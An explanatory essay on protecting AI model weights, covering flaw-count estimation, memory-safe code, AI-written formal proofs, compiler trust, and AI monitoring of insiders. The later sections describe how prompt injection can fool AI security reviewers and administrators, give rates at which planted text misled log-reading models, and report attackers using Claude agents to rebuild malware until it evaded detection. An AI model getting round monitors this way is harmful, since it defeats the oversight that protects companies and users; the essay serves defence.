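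But an "issue" could be anything from a zero-day that gives attackers access to the servers holding the weights to a setting that is slightly too permissive. Of the flaws that Anthropic and its Glasswing partners found, reviewers have so far rated about a quarter as high or critical. If the same share applied here, roughly 4,400 of the 18,000 issues would be serious, but that is a guess because internal systems differ from published software. We also can't tell from the count how many of the fixes were complete or how many issues Anthropic's models missed.

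Anthropic still needed people as well as models. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security and related work. According to Mathur, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted this.

### Estimating how many flaws are left

A company that has fixed thousands of software flaws can estimate how many remain by using the method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the fish in a second catch are marked.

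Suppose one search of a system finds 400 flaws, and a separate search finds 300, of which 200 were also in the first group. The second search found 200 of the 400 flaws already known, or half. If it is equally good at finding the unknown ones, its 300 flaws are half of the total, so the total is about 600:

N = 400 × 300 / 200 = 600

Together the two searches found 400 + 300 − 200 = 500 different flaws, so about 100 are left.

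This works only if a flaw found in one search is no more likely than any other flaw to turn up in the second. Two runs of the same model are far from meeting this condition, because they tend to notice and miss the same things. Suppose a system has 1,000 flaws, but the model can recognise only 500 of them. Each run finds 80% of those, or 400, and 320 flaws turn up in both. The formula gives 400 × 400 / 320 = 500. The company has found 480 flaws and thinks 20 are left, when there are really 520. A third run of the same model would make the company more confident in this wrong estimate.

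Counting errors can instead raise the estimate. If reports from two searches describe the same flaw differently and nobody notices, the overlap looks smaller than it is. In the original example, recognising only 150 of the 200 shared flaws would raise the estimate from 600 to 800. Anthropic's trouble with duplicates suggests this happens in practice.

Another method is to test the search on known flaws. Anthropic did this with 21 old bugs in four widely used pieces of software, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). They were logic bugs, where a program breaks a rule it should follow, often without crashing. The models got the unpatched code and had to produce an input that made the patched and unpatched versions behave differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Opus 4.5 found five, Mythos 5 found 11 and Mythos 5.2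 found 15.

If a search that finds 15 of every 21 flaws turns up 500 in a company's systems, the total is about 700. But newer models had memorized many of the older bugs from their training data. Mythos 5.2 found only five of the nine bugs that no model had memorized, and at that rate the total would be about 900. So 100, 200 or 400 flaws could remain, depending on the method used to estimate them. The highest figure is imprecise because it is based on only nine bugs, but it avoids two mistakes that make the others too low: treating similar searches as independent, and testing a model on bugs it has memorized.

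In the same experiment, Mythos 5 found 20 of the 21 bugs instead of 11 when Anthropic's researchers told it which rule each program was supposed to follow. It had missed bugs largely because it didn't know what each program was meant to do. A company that wants an independent second search could have its engineers write down those rules for the model, use another company's model, or hire people. It would learn more from any of these than from repeating the same search with the same model.

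### Whether defenders come out ahead

Defenders can search their own source code, while outsiders often have only the finished program. This advantage is smaller than it used to be. In Anthropic's study of patches, Mythos Preview worked out 18 of 21 Windows flaws without the source code, although it had the patches to show it where to look. Defenders have no such advantage with open-source code, because everyone can read it. Thieves also want an AI company's private code, and stealing it early could make every later attack easier.

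The company that trains the strongest model can also use it first, as Anthropic and its partners did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports no cyberattacks involving a Mythos-class model, though Anthropic can't see what states do with models of their own. This head start is short. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, guessed in April 2026 that models anyone can download would catch up at finding bugs in about six months.

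The most hopeful argument is that the supply of flaws is finite. Stamos thought there might be a huge but limited number that AI could exhaust, or that each new model might instead reveal kinds of flaws nobody had imagined. Schneier, who thinks AI is currently helping defenders more than attackers, expects discoveries to rise and then fall as the flaws run out. The fall had not started by September 2026, when Microsoft fixed a record of about 972 flaws, up from about 620 in August and 570 in July, according to Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*.

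Undiscovered flaws seem to be getting scarcer in some software. Besides the 21 bugs they were looking for, Anthropic's models found 316 others in older versions of the same four pieces of software. Maintainers had already fixed or knew about 189 of them, or 60%. Google now gets 15 times as many duplicate bug reports as in 2023, according to *Expanding Transparency*. But only 85 of the 14,090 flaws that NOVA found matched anything on public record, which suggests that people have barely searched most open-source projects. Anthropic's unreleased model also found dozens of serious flaws in Chrome, even though it is one of the most closely examined programs in the world. An AI company probably runs both closely examined software and software that people have barely searched.

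Engineers also keep adding flaws. If new code brings in *a* flaws a month, and a monthly search then removes a share *r* of all the flaws present, the number left after each search settles at

a × (1 − r) / r

If 100 new flaws appear each month and a monthly search removes half of all the flaws present, the number left after each search settles at 100. If the search removes 90%, it settles at about 11. This number doesn't depend on how many flaws there were at the start, so clearing the old ones makes no lasting difference unless the company keeps searching. If AI doubles the amount of new code and its quality stays the same, twice as many flaws remain. Searching code before it goes live would help most, because attackers could never use the flaws it caught.

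Attackers have also gained from the surge in discoveries so far. Google counted 141 flaws that attackers used between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. It thinks most of the growth came from flaws that were already public, possibly because AI helps attackers analyse patches and announcements. An AI research agent found one flaw that a group of attackers began using within four days of its disclosure. Zero-day attacks rose more slowly, from an average of eight to 11 a month, but there were 22 in August.

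Brundage concedes that attackers only need to succeed once. Suppose a system has 100 remaining flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the attacker has a 1% chance of finding each. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Removing 90 of the flaws cuts that to about 10%, which is a big improvement but still a high risk for something as valuable as the weights.

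The defender's position looks better if the attacker has to get through several layers. With three layers of 100 flaws each, the chance of getting through all three is about 25%. With ten flaws in each, it is below 0.1%. All these numbers are made up, and the calculation assumes that the layers don't share software, because otherwise one flaw might open all of them. Still, the calculation shows why fixing flaws helps much more in a system already divided into separate parts.

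Finding and fixing software flaws doesn't help against an attacker who doesn't need one. Anthropic reports that an espionage group it links to the Russian state used Claude to automate most of its operations against more than 20 organisations, including government ministries and defence companies. When security software detected one of the group's tools, AI agents rebuilt it until it escaped detection. The group mostly got in by tricking people into granting access through genuine sign-in pages, which no patch can prevent.

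## Rewriting the software and proving it correct

Fixing flaws one at a time never ends as long as engineers keep adding code. A company can instead build software in which whole kinds of flaw can't occur. Roughly in order of increasing effort and strength, it can remove code it doesn't need, write in a language that rules out common mistakes, replace outside software with its own, and prove mathematically that its most important programs do what they should.

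### Removing code nobody needs

Attackers can't exploit flaws in code they can't reach. Anthropic used Claude to look for needlessly exposed code in 25 open-source projects and reported 493 issues, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026). Some code was reachable by default although the default setup didn't need it, and some ran before the program had checked who was making the request. All 11 projects that were meant to restrict functions to logged-in users had code that people who hadn't logged in could reach.

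Some combinations of settings also switched off security controls without warning. Claude found 94 of them among the projects' more than 17,000 settings, according to TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. In one, which had existed for 21 years, an administrator could set a server to require a certificate from every client, but a second setting would make it accept connections from anyone.

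OpenSSH, which engineers use to log in to remote servers, had about 4,500 lines of experimental cryptographic code that people could reach without logging in, even if the administrator had excluded the algorithm it implements. This happened because the program processed a client's key before checking whether that type of key was allowed. The maintainers moved the check earlier, then fixed two gaps Claude found in the new version. The changes cut the code that someone can reach before logging in by about a fifth.

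Nobody had to find a flaw in that code to make it safer, but the gain is modest. In the earlier made-up example of 100 flaws, each with a 1% chance of discovery, putting 20 of them out of reach lowers the attacker's chance of finding at least one from 63% to about 55%. An AI company can cut much more than that from its own servers. OpenSSH's maintainers have to serve millions of users with different needs, but a machine that only loads weights and answers requests needs very few features.

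### Memory-safe languages

The Linux kernel and much of the other software that an AI model runs on are written in C or C++. These languages let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data. An attacker who controls what gets written can overwrite nearby memory and sometimes take over the program.

Memory-safe languages, such as Rust and Python, prevent this. Rust's compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, rejects code that might use memory after freeing it. Rust programs also check that each position in a list is in range before reading or writing there. If it isn't, the program stops, so the mistake can still cause a crash but no longer gives an attacker control.

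Google reported in 2024 that memory flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%. Its engineers had mostly left the old code alone and written new code in memory-safe languages. This worked because old code gets safer as people find and fix its flaws, so a company can get much of the benefit of memory-safe languages without rewriting all its old code.

AI makes rewriting software faster, but it hasn't sped up checking the result much. Claude wrote a first version of Anthropic's main customer interface in Rust in about a week, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026). Testing and human review then took months, so faster coding could have saved only about another week. The old version was in Python, which is already memory-safe, so this example doesn't show how much safer rewriting makes software. The reported benefit was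 a reduction of about 70% in processor time.

Memory safety also doesn't prevent missing permission checks. Most of the flaws that Palo Alto Networks' NOVA system found in open-source projects were kinds that fuzzers usually miss, so switching to Rust would probably not have removed most of them. Rust also lets programmers turn off some of its protections in sections marked "unsafe", which they sometimes have to do in low-level code that controls hardware.

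### Replacing other companies' software

As Mathur reported, Anthropic is replacing outside products with internal software that Claude is helping to write. This means the company doesn't have to wait for suppliers to fix flaws. It also removes possible ways in for attackers, since a spy could plant malicious code in a supplier's next update.

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that an intruder had got into some of its sales, human resources and IT systems through another company's business software, according to Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026). Anthropic said that the intruder hadn't reached model weights, source code or customers' messages, and that it had closed off the access and disabled the software the same day. The incident supports the case for having fewer suppliers, but it also suggests that separating business systems from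 the weights matters more, because an in-house program could have had a flaw too.

An internal replacement can be much smaller than the original, since it needs only the features the company uses. Attackers also can't read its source code unless they steal it.

But the code is new, and new code tends to have more flaws. Google's 2024 figures suggest that five-year-old code has between three and seven times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. An internal program also lacks the many outside readers that a popular open-source library has, including other companies' AI systems. Those readers can still miss flaws for a long time, as the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD showed.

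AI can review code as many times as a company wants to pay for. Anthropic now sells a service called Claude Ship, in which agents review code changes, fix problems and can approve the changes. Anthropic warns that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities (Kobie, 2026, *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*). If Claude writes, reviews and approves a program, a kind of mistake that Claude tends to overlook can get through all three stages. A company could hire outside reviewers or use a competitor's model, but that would give more people access to code it wants to keep private.

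Replacement therefore makes most sense for small, simple pieces of software, especially if the company uses only a fraction of the original's features. It makes much less sense for an operating system or a cryptographic library, because the company would lose decades of other people's bug fixes. The main exception would be a replacement that has been proved correct.

### How a proof works

Suppose a company wants a gate in front of its weights that releases a file only after two different people approve. The login system has already established who is making each request, and the staff list doesn't change. The program keeps a set of names, which starts empty:

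```
approvers = empty set

approve(person):
    if person is in Staff:
        add person to approvers

release(file):
    if approvers has at least 2 members:
        send file
```

The specification is that whenever the gate sends a file, two different members of staff have already approved a release. In symbols, for any file *f*:

sent(f) ⇒ there are a, b in Staff with a ≠ b, approved(a) and approved(b)

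To prove this, an engineer looks for a fact that stays true however people use the program. Here, that fact is that everyone in the set is a staff member who has approved a release.

1. At the start the set is empty, so the fact holds.
2. The approve step adds a name only if that person is on the staff and has just approved, so the fact still holds afterwards.
3. The release step doesn't change the set, so it can't make the fact false.
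4. The fact therefore holds after any number of steps in any order.
5. The gate sends a file only if the set has at least two members, and a set can't contain the same name twice. So two different members of staff must have approved.

The proof covers every possible sequence of requests. A person or an AI writes its steps in a language such as Lean or Rocq, and a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before.

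This gate meets its specification but is insecure. On Monday, Alice and Bob approve the release of a harmless log file. Their names stay in the set because nothing removes them. On Tuesday, Carol asks for the weights, and the gate sends them to her. This meets the specification because two members of staff had approved a release, even though it was for a different file.

The mistake is in the specification, which should have required both people to approve the file being sent. To meet that requirement, the program would have to record each file's approvers separately. Anyone who tried to prove that the old program met the new specification would fail and discover the problem.

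The improved specification also has gaps. Alice might control two accounts, or someone might swap a file's contents after it is approved. A gate that never sends anything would also satisfy both specifications, so engineers must also require the gate to send a file once two people have approved it.

### What proofs cost before AI

The best-known proof of a real system is for seL4, a microkernel, which is a very small operating-system core that keeps programs apart. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a proof of about 200,000 lines for a kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code. The team spent about two person-years designing and writing the kernel and about 20 on the proof. Of those 20, 11 were specific to seL4, and the rest went largely into tools and methods they could reuse. They thought they could build and prove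 a similar kernel in about eight person-years the next time.

Proving seL4 correct took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, the Linux kernel, which passed 40 million lines in early 2025, would take about 92,000 person-years. The comparison is crude, because some of the work on seL4 was a one-off and Linux was never designed to be easy to prove. But it explains why engineers have mostly reserved formal proof for small, critical programs.

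Proofs also need upkeep. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes some memory-handling code that Ochem, who works for a company that sells verification tools, had proved correct seven years earlier. The code still worked, but the newest version of the proving tool could no longer complete the proof. Repairing the proof would have taken several days that he didn't have, so he gave the job to an AI agent. An AI company changes its software constantly, so a proof that takes months to repair after each change would be nearly useless to it.

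### What AI has proved

AI systems were recently mediocre at writing software and proving it correct. DafnyBench tests whether models can fill in the hints a prover needs to verify 782 programs written in the verification language Dafny. Claude 3 Opus managed 68% when the test came out, and later models have done much better, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). Another benchmark, with more than 12,000 problems, gives models a specification and has them write both the program and the proof. When that benchmark was released, the success rate in Lean was only 27%. Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, reports in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps on its own but still needed an expert to manage the project.

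Those scores are now a poor guide to what AI can do. An internal Anthropic model turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with only occasional guidance from people, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. Software is a different problem, because its rules are messier than those of mathematics and someone has to write down what each program should do. But AI systems have now also proved properties of real software.

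Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest effort so far, a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company. Claude took existing fuzz tests for open-source libraries from Google's OSS-Fuzz project and turned them into specifications. Each specification required that no input under 64 megabytes cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote proofs about the libraries' machine code, and Rocq checked them.

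EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reported that Claude completed these proofs across 123 libraries. The attempt also exposed flaws that years of fuzzing had missed. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, one flaw in an image decoder appeared only with more than two gigabytes of memory and an input of about 64 megabytes, which a fuzzer would be very unlikely to produce. Claude fixed flaws that it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected software.

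Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code project used agents running Gemini 4 Carbon to try to prove that the encryption code in Signal, a private messaging app, does what its specification requires. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* that the agents wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean about the mathematics behind the protocol and 5.3 million about the program's machine code. They flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review.

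| Software | What the proof covers | Lines of proof | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | The kernel's C code does what its specification requires | 200,000 | People, in about 20 person-years |
| Signal's encryption library | The compiled program does what its specification requires | 6.5 million | Gemini 4 agents, with people guiding and reviewing |
| 123 open-source libraries | 239 entry points don't crash on inputs under 64 MB | 180 million | Claude |

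The 180 million lines reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average almost 1.5 million per library. That is over seven times the length of seL4's whole proof, for a much weaker property. Proofs about machine code are naturally longer, and Claude had little reason to keep them short. Length matters less than it used to because nobody has to read a proof that a computer can check, but it still affects how long checking takes and how much work is needed when the software changes.

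These results don't yet cover the software that an AI company runs. The proofs for the 123 libraries apply to programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. Most data centres use x86 or Arm chips, and their software does many things at once. In October 2026, the security firm Zellic published what it believes is the first computer-checked proof covering everything that one ordinary x86 Linux program does as it runs (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Zellic built the proof with leading AI models guided by experts.

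Proving that software doesn't crash also gives weights little protection. The faulty gate, for example, never crashes. A company would want to prove that its approval gate, its egress limit and the software that keeps users apart can't release the weights without permission. Experts interviewed for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked this kind of formal verification ninth among the most important areas for AI security, and gave unauthorised exfiltration as an example of what it should prevent. They ranked AI that writes more secure code fifth.

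Those programs can be small, so they are the obvious place to start. If one verified program is the only route out of the network, an attacker who exploits a flaw elsewhere might be able to read the weights but not get them out of the network. This works only if there is no other route, which depends on the cables and the building as much as on the software.

### Who writes the specification

Proofs are becoming easier to produce much faster than good specifications are. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's software kits into Lean and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, agreed in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bugs were real, but argued that a run like this doesn't show the code is correct. A checked proof covers only the specification and the simplified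 model of the program that the AI wrote. They sell help with that problem, but the faulty gate supports their argument.

An AI that writes both the specification and the program can build the same misunderstanding of the request into both. The proof then succeeds, and the misunderstanding is harder to notice than if there were no proof. Researchers have begun to test for this. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) introduces a 400-problem benchmark that scores both whether a model's specification covers what the user wanted and whether the code passes. *VerusEval* (2026) also evaluates AI-written specifications on more than whether a verifier accepts them.

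Even experts have trouble keeping a specification consistent with the software. Anthropic and several partners built FlashProve, which lets a customer check that a particular model produced a particular reply. The system exists as a paper, a protocol proved correct in Lean, and running code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the developers don't promise that the three match. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand.

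People can do this for a short specification. The gate's specification fits on one line, and a few engineers discussing it for an afternoon could probably spot the missing file name. They could also have other models search for harmful behaviour that the specification allows, such as Carol's request. A specification for an entire training cluster would be far too long to examine this way, which is another reason to verify small programs.

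### What a proof leaves out

Even with a perfect specification, a proof depends on assumptions about everything around the program, including the hardware. One assumption is that memory keeps whatever the program puts there. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of a memory chip over and over until bits in the neighbouring rows change. An attacker who could do this on the gate's server might add a second name to the set of approvers without calling the approve step.

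Specifications also tend to describe a program's output and leave out its physical behavior. An attacker can sometimes work out a secret key through side channels, such as how long a program takes to use the key or how much power the chip draws. Engineers can write specifications that rule out some side channels, for example by requiring that the program take the same time whatever the key is, but they have to anticipate each one.

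A proof also can't show whether someone bribed, threatened or deceived Alice and Bob into approving a release. And Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

Testing software that already has a proof can expose bad assumptions. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), AI agents built an interpreter for a set of 47 instructions, with proofs in Rocq. The researchers tested the finished program with a fuzzer for 12 hours, and it handled 98.2 million inputs without crashing. A crash would have pointed to a mistake in the specification, the assumptions or the tools, which the proof couldn't have revealed.

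### Trusting the compiler and the proof checker

A computer runs the machine code that a compiler makes from the source code engineers read, and the compiler can have flaws too. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's search for logic bugs found previously unknown ones in the Rust compiler and in the Linux component that decides whether small programs are safe to run inside the kernel. The search also found one in Caliptra, security firmware that is meant to ensure a chip runs only approved firmware. That flaw could have let unverified firmware run.

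A compiler can also be malicious without any sign of it in the source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Compilers are programs, and engineers usually build each new version with the previous one. Thompson's attack takes advantage of that:

1. The attacker changes the compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
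2. The attacker makes a further change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a new version of itself, it adds both changes to the new version.
3. The attacker builds this compiler once, then restores the original source code.

The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, so reading every line of it would not reveal the attack. But the old compiler still inserts the attack into every login program and every new compiler that engineers build with it.

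The standard defence uses a second, unrelated compiler. David A. Wheeler developed it under the name "diverse double-compiling". Call the suspect compiler A and the unrelated one B:

1. Compile A's source code with A. Call the result A1.
2. Compile A's source code with B. The result, B1, should behave just like A because it comes from the same source, although its machine code will look different.
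3. Compile A's source code again, this time with B1. Call the result B2.
4. Compare A1 with B2. If A is honest, they should be identical down to the last bit.

If A contains Thompson's attack, A1 inherits it and B2 doesn't, so the two differ. B can have other flaws as long as it compiles A's source correctly and is free of the same attack. The method works only if compiling the same source twice gives the same result, which engineers have to arrange. Even then, it shows only that the compiler matches its source code, so someone still has to check that the source isn't malicious.

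Another approach is to prove properties of the machine code directly, as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Zellic did. The seL4 proof originally assumed the compiler was correct, and researchers extended it to the machine code in 2013. A malicious compiler can't undermine such a proof, because the proof covers whatever the compiler produced. The company has to trust the proof checker and the mathematical description of the chip instead.

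Proof checkers have had bugs too, but the part that must be correct is small. Lean accepts a proof only if a short core program, the kernel, has checked and accepted every step. Programmers have written versions of this kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Mathematicians already rely on this for proofs that nobody could read, including the 17 million lines behind the Riemann hypothesis. A company could also run the proof of its approval gate through several checkers.

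Both defences depend on the second tool being independent of the first. If one AI model wrote both compilers or all the checkers, they might share a mistake or, if the model were untrustworthy, a deliberate flaw. To reduce this risk, B could be a compiler that people wrote before AI could program, stored on a disc that nobody has altered since.

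## Using AI to watch staff and restrict their access

A spy who had stolen one employee's password and bribed another would get the weights through even a flawless approval gate, because both approvals would look legitimate. The employees best placed to steal weights are those who have lasting access to the systems that process them or can request temporary access. According to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, the company's protections for weights didn't yet cover this group, which the report calls sophisticated insiders.

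Security staff have long known of policies that would help, such as checking everything an employee does on a sensitive machine. Few companies follow them thoroughly, because they take an enormous amount of work and someone then has to watch the checkers. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that AI could make such policies affordable by providing cheap labour. Most people who hoped AI would improve security were thinking about hardening software instead. Shlegeris concentrated on insiders because most outside attackers first have to take over an insider's account. He assumed the AI wasn't itself trying to undermine security.

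### Four measures that used to cost too much

Take Dave, an engineer who looks after a server that holds weights and wants to free some disk space. Shlegeris's basic proposal is that an AI should review every action Dave takes:

1. Dave types a command. Before it runs, the system sends it to an AI, along with what he has been doing.
2. The AI judges how suspicious the command is.
3. If it looks harmless, it runs.
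4. If it looks slightly suspicious, it runs, but someone reviews it later.
5. If it looks very suspicious, the AI blocks it and alerts one of Dave's colleagues.

Companies already require a second person's approval for a few dangerous actions. An AI could give every action a similar check.

The weakness is that Dave may know the server better than the AI does, so he could write a command that looks like tidying up but does something else. Shlegeris therefore also suggested having an AI do sensitive tasks so that people need no access. Dave would write "please free some disk space", and an AI administrator would work out the commands and run them, so he could no longer type commands on the server himself. A spy in Dave's position would have to get the AI to write a harmful command with a plain-English request, which is harder than writing the command directly. If the AI did most of the work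 on these servers, the company would also have fewer people to vet.

Fine-grained permissions limit what each person or program can do. Dave's clean-up script, for example, might only be allowed to delete files in one temporary folder. Linux has had a tool for this, SELinux, for many years, but Shlegeris thought companies mostly avoid it because it is so annoying to set up. Someone has to write perhaps a hundred lines of rules for a script, run it, find out which permission was missing, and try again. An AI can do this tedious work quickly. But if it grants every permission a script was refused, a malicious script will get all the access it requests, so someone has to question requests that don't fit the script's purpose, such as a clean-up script trying to read the weights.

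Shlegeris's remaining measure is to have an AI investigate every alert. Companies already have software that flags unusual events, such as an employee logging in at three in the morning. Finding out why the employee logged in takes much longer, because an investigator has to read the code they were running, check whether a server had broken down that night, and see whether they have done this before. Human staff give most alerts a quick look at best.

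Shlegeris didn't think these arguments showed that SL5 would be easy. He was very unsure how much they would reduce the overall risk, but suspected that a company with powerful AI could make it much harder for insiders to get large amounts of data out. That would do more to protect the weights than to protect algorithmic secrets.

### The arithmetic of alerts

Suppose a company's staff and their AI agents run a million commands a day, and the AI reviewer wrongly flags 0.1% of them. That makes 1,000 false alerts a day. If an AI investigator clears 99% of those, people have to look at only ten:

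1,000,000 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.99) = 10

The saving is large. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports that a person typically needs half an hour to analyse an alert. At that rate, 1,000 alerts would take 500 hours, or the working day of more than 60 analysts, while ten would take five hours.

These made-up numbers aren't extreme. According to *CORTEX* (2025), security teams often get tens of thousands of alerts a day. Some studies found that nearly 99% were false, although recent industry surveys put the share at 40–45%.

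The investigator may also clear real attacks, so the amount of work it saves doesn't show how well it catches them. If the reviewer flags 90% of attacks and the investigator forwards 60% of those to people, they see only 54% of attacks.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI investigators dismiss alerts caused by an attack. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity on a company network, including a staged attack, and gave the AI investigators 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. For each alert, the AI had to search the logs and either dismiss it or pass it to a person. The researchers tested five common ways of organising this work, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Each dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts.

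A major reason was that the AI treated an empty search as evidence that the activity was harmless. One design dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, compared with 30% when they found something. Asking the AI to reconsider its decisions made it less accurate. In one design, this corrected 16 mistakes but reversed 79 correct decisions.

Tsegai and colleagues then split the work between several agents. One directs the search and reaches a verdict, another challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a judge makes the final decision, requiring more evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. This design dismissed only 3% of the attack alerts. The table applies the results to a day with 1,000 false alerts, assuming each takes half an hour to review.

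| Investigator | Attack alerts wrongly dismissed | False alerts left for people | Time they take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the five common designs | 40% | About 1 | 30 minutes |
| Redesigned version | 3% | About 12 | 6 hours |

If a company chose its AI investigator by how much work it saved, it would pick the one that missed 40% of the attack alerts. The redesigned version costs less than hiring another analyst. It also worked nearly as well with a small model that anyone can download, so how a company organises the investigation may matter more than which model it uses.

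These results provide little evidence about catching spies on the staff. Nearly all the attack alerts came from noisy scans of web servers, and only two involved someone gaining extra privileges. An insider who copies a file he is allowed to read may leave almost nothing for a search to find, and the common designs did worst when there was little to find.

On the other hand, a spy usually has to do more than one suspicious thing. If each of five steps has an independent 54% chance of reaching a person, the chance that none does is about 2%. But the chances probably aren't independent, because an AI that accepts Dave's excuse for the first step is likely to accept it for the rest.

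The people who review the last ten alerts each day can also miss attacks. If one real attack reaches them every 100 days, they read about 1,000 false alerts for each real one. Anthropic noticed a similar problem among employees who were supposed to check unfamiliar commands from AI coding agents before running them. Even simple disguises seemed to fool the employees, probably because almost every command they saw was harmless.

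### The AI administrator as a target

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied to Shlegeris that the more power a company gives its security systems, the more dangerous they become. Spies like to target system administrators because they can use those accounts to reach almost everything and cover their tracks. An AI administrator would be an equally valuable target, and an insider might need only one message to fool it. The insider could then use the AI to gain more access, delete evidence and forge logs that incriminate anyone who noticed.

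Gwern also feared something like an autoimmune disease, in which security AIs treat any employee who investigates them as an insider threat. He pointed out that security is harder to test than most of the work companies want to give AI. If AI researchers design a new model, the company can test whether it is smarter than the old one, but a new security system may seem fine until the first serious attacker finds a mistake that all of them overlooked.

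The main way to fool such an AI is prompt injection, which is planting text where the AI will read it so that the AI follows the attacker's instructions. In December 2025, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explained why this is hard to prevent in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Databases once had a similar problem, with attackers typing commands into forms meant for names and addresses. Engineers could fix it because a database can keep commands and data separate. A language model receives both as one text and predicts what comes next. Training can make the model more likely to ignore planted instructions, but David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

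The evidence so far supports his caution. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) found that planted text misled a small, older model reading security logs 27% of the time on average, and 12% with the paper's strongest defence. Newer models may do better, but a state would put more effort into its attacks than two researchers did.

### Shlegeris's answers

Shlegeris discussed the risk of trickery in his original argument. He hoped that researchers would make models much harder to fool, or at least build software that detects when someone has fooled one. He also gave two answers that don't depend on better models.

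One is that a spy can't keep trying. An attack that would work on the hundredth attempt is useless if the company catches and fires the spy after the first. How much this helps depends on how often failed attempts get noticed. Suppose each attempt fools the AI with probability q, and each failed attempt gets the spy caught with probability c. A spy who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

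q / (q + c − qc)

If q is 12%, a figure borrowed from Pandey and Bhujang for illustration, the spy's chance of success stays at 12% when every failure gets them caught. It rises to 21% if half do, and to 58% if only one in ten does. So as well as blocking a suspicious command, someone has to find out who tried it and why. David C gives similar advice, since attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failures can warn defenders early.

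Shlegeris acknowledged that spies could also go home and practise on public models, or have colleagues in their own government do it. This is a problem if the defending AI is publicly available. Anthropic's monitor for its coding agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which anyone could pay to use, although a spy wouldn't necessarily know the monitor's instructions. A company would make practice harder by using a model it has never released.

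An outsider with a stolen account also risks much less than an employee does. If the company notices, the outsider loses the account and can try again with another.

Shlegeris's other answer is to keep the AI from reading anything the attacker wrote. An AI that investigates strange network traffic can work from the times, destinations and amount of data, which leave little room for planted instructions. This should work well for many alerts, but it can't work for reviewing commands or code, because the AI has to read the attacker's text to judge it.

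It doesn't work for the AI administrator either, since the administrator has to read Dave's request. David C recommends that an AI reading someone's text have no more privileges than that person. But the AI administrator was meant to do things that Dave isn't allowed to do. Under this rule, it could do them only if Dave had the same privileges, and then the company would gain nothing by using it.

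A compromise is to give the administrator a short list of permitted tasks and enforce the list with ordinary software, which nobody can talk into making an exception. The administrator could restart a server or delete temporary files, but sending the weights anywhere would still require two people and the approval gate. It could add entries to the logs but never delete them. The spy would then gain much less by fooling it.

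Gwern's objection is strong against an AI administrator with broad powers but much weaker against Shlegeris's other measures. If a spy fools an AI that can only raise alerts, the company is no worse off than it would be without the AI, unless it has relaxed other controls because it trusted the AI. Permission rules are safer still, because an AI can write them in advance, engineers can check them, and ordinary software then applies them without reading messages.

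### What companies already do

AI companies now review many actions automatically. At Anthropic, Claude checks proposed code changes for mistakes, obvious security flaws, and differences between intended and actual behavior. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), changes to infrastructure code now go through automated review before they take effect. As part of a wider security effort, the company also reduced the number of accounts, both human and automated, with standing access to systems that contain weights. The inclusion of automated accounts suggests that Anthropic shares some of Gwern's concern.

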